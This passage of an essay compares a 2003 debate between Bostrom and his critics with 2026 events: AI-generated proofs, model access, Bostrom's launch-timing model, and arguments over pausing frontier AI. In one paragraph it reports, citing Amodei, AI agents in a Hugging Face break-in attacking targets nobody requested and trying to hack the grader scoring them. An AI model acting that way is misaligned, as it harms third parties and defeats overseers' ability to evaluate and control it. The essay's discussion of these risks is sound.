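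An example from the mathematician Roman Sauer bears on Fuller's doubt about heuristics. One of his favourite tricks, which he borrowed from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods), is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object that is easier to handle. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". An old human heuristic had worked on problems that people had not solved, much as Bostrom had expected, though the machine learned it from the literature rather than from a copied brain.

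Fuller can still say that people posed all these problems, and in a form that makes it easy to tell whether an answer is right. AI does worse when it also has to choose the question. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. The people who grant recognition are still undecided. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its president told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision is pending, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

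Fuller questioned whether people in 2050 would find superior machines "profoundly disorienting", and Bostrom replied that he had taken no position on that. djbinder reports that most mathematicians are already "shocked and disoriented".

It is less clear whether the proofs will change anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, but he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. Still, he has no doubt that the ideas would lead to useful things if the relevant mathematicians came to understand them. This is close to Fuller's view that knowledge has to reach enough people before it matters. Aaronson also mentions the alternative of letting AI understand and apply the ideas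 as well. If that works, Fuller's critical mass could consist largely of machines.

### From access to adaptation

In 2015 Fuller returned to the dispute with an essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. This time he argued that Bostrom treated risk only as a threat and severely underestimated how well people adapt. He no longer asked who would have the machines. Fuller preferred a "proactionary" attitude, which means looking for the opportunities that an upheaval creates. His model was Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credited that kind of planning with benefits including the internet, which grew partly out of the US Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack.

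Fuller also objected that Bostrom distinguished too sharply between people and machines and left out cyborgs, who are partly both. He thought the main danger was "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want whatever future they think most likely, because that makes them feel secure. A later generation may then approve of a change that their grandparents would have hated.

The charge about the sharp line is a little unfair to Bostrom, who had proposed running human brains on computers. The point about adaptation is stronger, but it depends on how quickly the change comes. Fuller allows that the necessary shift in values may take a new generation. If Bostrom's estimate of fourteen years were right, machines would go from matching people to thinking a hundred times faster before a child born at the start had left school.

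Sayash Kapoor (not the Rakesh Kapoor who wrote in the 2003 symposium), Bommasani and Narayanan also focus on people and organisations. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They therefore ask how trials could become faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

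Fuller thought in 2003 that powerful machines would matter little until ordinary people could get them. Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and think the delay will come from what hospitals, firms and governments must do after they have them. They also accept the consequences claim that Fuller seemed to reject, and dispute only how fast the consequences would come. They differ most clearly from Bostrom over the assembler, the device that in his reply would remove all such obstacles, because they criticise the belief that superintelligence will do this. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet, and cited Bostrom as a source of the opposing view, that AI resembles a separate species.

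Figures for 2026 partly support each side. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that it gained 200 million users in two months. This is the kind of spread Fuller asked for, though it happened without assemblers.

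The strongest models have not spread in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Such models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 372 results. The companies have held them back largely because they have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Cost is not the obstacle, since Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which many middle-class people could afford.

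So a machine that few people can use has transformed a field of knowledge, while the models that a billion people use have had far more direct contact with everyday life. This is a limited test of the consequences claim, since even the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. The next stage may fit Bostrom's argument better. Mills describes a proposal to keep the best models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Many people would then have what the machines make, though few would have the machines themselves, as Bostrom described, with ordinary commerce in place of the assemblers. A drug developed this way would still have to go through trials.

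## Is it desirable, and should it be slowed?

Rakesh Kapoor thought people should not want human-level machines. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and said it had no link with human moral or spiritual values. He asked whether it would help the poorer half of the world, including the 1.2 billion people then living on less than $1 a day, or help with climate change, the destruction of ecosystems, war and hatred.

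Bostrom replied that if Kapoor meant these questions as a demand, it was a very high standard for a new technology, since even slight help with one of the problems could be hugely valuable. Bostrom added that superintelligence had a better chance of solving all of them than almost any other technology.

Kapoor, as Bostrom quotes him, didn't set that standard. He asked whether AI would "help us to overcome" poverty and hunger, and a technology can help without ending them. Bostrom's answer covers what AI might do, but not who would benefit. Many poor people in 2003 lacked things that already existed and cost little. Oral rehydration salts, which treat the dehydration caused by diarrhoea, cost a few cents a packet, yet diarrhoea was still killing well over a million young children a year. Better inventions alone would not have saved them. Bostrom agreed that the world's inequalities were vast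 and unfair, but he did not explain how intelligent machines would reduce them.

Kapoor's list also suggests that futurists who discuss superintelligence are neglecting hunger and war. Critics now often argue, similarly, that talk of human extinction from AI distracts from present harms such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about public worry, but it bears less on Kapoor's complaint, because experts and governments could still be spending their time and money on the wrong problem.

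Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In his response, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself. If he is right, Kapoor's question about who benefits also matters for safety, because the people choosing to develop AI quickly also profit from doing so.

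Kapoor also raised Bostrom's involvement in transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He suspected AI researchers of treating technology as an end in itself, or of caring only about the thrill. Bostrom answered that transhumanism tries to guide technology ethically towards broad human benefit, and that he had written the target article because he was deeply concerned about where AI would lead. His reply answers the charge about his motives but gives no reason to expect transhumanism to succeed in guiding technology this way.

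### Harm without hostility

Bostrom did not reply to the charge that AI is "value-less", though he could have agreed with much of it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, he argued that a superintelligence need not share any human values. His example was a machine whose highest goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He wrote that a machine could be dangerous because its makers designed it to serve only a select group of people, or because well-meaning programmers made a mistake in its goals. The first danger is very close to Kapoor's worry about who benefits.

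The reply mentions "risks of various sorts of disasters" and the weapons that AIs might design, but not how a machine's own goals could cause harm. This omission weakens Bostrom's answers to Jenkins. When she objected that "outsmart" suggested machines plotting against people, he conceded the point and moved on. But a machine can be dangerous without being hostile. The paperclip machine destroys people because it can use the planet for something else.

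Jenkins sensibly advised checking that the threat was real before feeling threatened. Bostrom answered only her remark about the ability to "just be", joking that he had several gadgets in a box under his bed that "just are". The paperclip argument would have answered her advice much better than the joke.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly resembles Bostrom's example. According to Amodei, the AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

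### Three questions in a parenthesis

Bostrom accepted that creating machine intelligence would involve considerable risks. Partly in a parenthesis, he raised three questions about them:

1. Would machine intelligence increase total risk, given that it might also reduce other dangers?
2. If so, would the risks outweigh the benefits?
3. If they would, would trying to slow development reduce the risks?

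Bostrom left all three questions open. He called it "very far from obvious" that machine intelligence would increase total risk or that slowing it would help.

In Bostrom's sequence, slowing comes up only if the risks outweigh the benefits. But a technology can be worth having and still be better if it comes later, just as a patient who is sure to gain from an operation may do better to wait a month for a more skilled surgeon. Amodei holds this kind of view about AI, and it does not fit into Bostrom's sequence.

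Bostrom was less neutral in the ethics paper, where he argued that somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, so people would have to face its risks anyway. If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help control nanotechnology's dangers; otherwise, people would have to survive both in turn. He concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to carry the least overall risk.

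Yet in "Astronomical Waste", another 2003 paper, he showed that, counting everyone who might live in the future, even very long delays could in theory be best if they made human extinction less likely. The two papers are compatible, because a delay might not lower the risk, even though it would be worthwhile if it did.

*Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about the control problem, which the reply omitted. Bostrom distinguishes a "state risk", which grows the longer the world stays in a dangerous condition, from a "step risk", which comes with a single transition. Waiting adds to state risks but gives people time to prepare for a step risk. He also notes that anyone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to want faster progress, since most of them will otherwise die before the benefits arrive. Miles Brundage reviewed the book in *Futures* in 2015 under the title "Taking superintelligence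 seriously", which is close to the title of Bostrom's reply.

### When to launch

The interests of people now alive are the whole basis of the calculation that Bostrom (2026) makes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

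(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom himself warns is hypothetical and has no clinical evidence behind it, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026). If the new medicine added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

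People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly gain in safety exceeds the loss from people dying before the launch. In the basic version of his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate of safety progress. The formula gives these waits:

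| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | Unchanged |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the model, a long wait is best only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth it, and if progress is very fast, the work is soon done. When safety improves by 10 percent a year, the model's optimal policy is to launch a machine that has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

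The death rate in the basic model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. That is less than a third of the 2.5 percent he assumes, which he chose to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away. Using 0.76 percent in the formula, with a starting risk of 20 percent and a yearly improvement of 10 percent, lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, but it would still be much longer than 8 months.

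In Bostrom's more detailed versions, valuing the near future above the distant future usually delays the launch, as does caution about gambling with one's life, while expecting life to be much better afterwards brings it forward. He also argues that the best time to pause is after engineers can build the machine but before they deploy it widely, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the safety work. He expects rapid progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns, so the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

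### Whose lives and whose consent?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom influenced his thinking about AI more than almost anyone, but he finds the argument reckless. His first objection is that it excludes future generations, whose welfare was central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone challenges it, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. The criticism is partly fair, because the paper ends with a practical slogan.

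Excluding future people also largely determines the result. Extinction would prevent every future life, while a delay of some years would do comparatively little harm if the future is long. Someone who counts future people could therefore accept all of Bostrom's figures about risk and still want to wait much longer.

Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, and plenty of people accept dangerous surgery, though they choose that risk for themselves, whereas launching the AI would expose everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

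The paper, written 23 years later, does contain an argument relevant to Kapoor's criticism. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for launching sooner.

That holds only if poor people get the medicine. Bostrom leaves the wider question of who would gain outside the paper's scope, but the answer greatly affects the result. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of receiving the treatment and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. A successful launch then raises that person's life expectancy to only 53.6 years, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 25 percent. If nothing else about life improves, a person with no chance of treatment should accept no risk. The argument that poor people should want superintelligence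 soon therefore depends on the answer to the question Kapoor asked in 2003.

### How much slower?

Bostrom's case for a late pause resembles Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. The main difference is that Bostrom would generally hurry until engineers can build human-level AI, while Amodei wants to slow down already, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development.

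Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

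By Bostrom's own reasoning, a small reduction in risk would justify such delays. About 7 million people, or 0.09 percent of the world's population, die in six weeks. Even if the delay postponed superintelligent medicine by the full six weeks, it would be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by roughly eight points.

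It is less clear whether a short delay would make AI any safer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

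Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. These dangers depend on who pauses. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, it cannot last the many years that Lifland wants.

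Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause. But wolajacy also says that chips would keep improving, so the argument supports a slow restart better than no restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long stop is unlikely, since people would hardly forget about a technology with such benefits. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Her reply is persuasive to those who think the present risk is large, but the comparison is unfair to anyone who thinks it is small.

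### Lines of struggle

Ravetz had called the target article a useful warning that would let people outline "the lines of struggle" without further delay. Bostrom objected that this made fighting for something, no matter what, sound more important than considering all sides. He said people understood so little about the consequences that they should keep open minds and try not to polarise the debate from the outset.

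Bostrom still has this worry in the 2026 paper, where he warns that agitation for a pause could radicalise some people and polarise attitudes so badly that institutions can no longer make careful policy. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often using language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. Häggström calls this a strawman. He asks how anyone could discuss Amodei's own phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", without sounding like science fiction.

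Bostrom's plea for open minds was sensible in 2003, when nobody knew what the machines would be like or who would build them. But keeping an open mind does not remove real conflicts of interest, and his own model implies that some exist. An 80-year-old who cares mainly about living longer has good reason to oppose a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait that long at little risk and have a safer launch.
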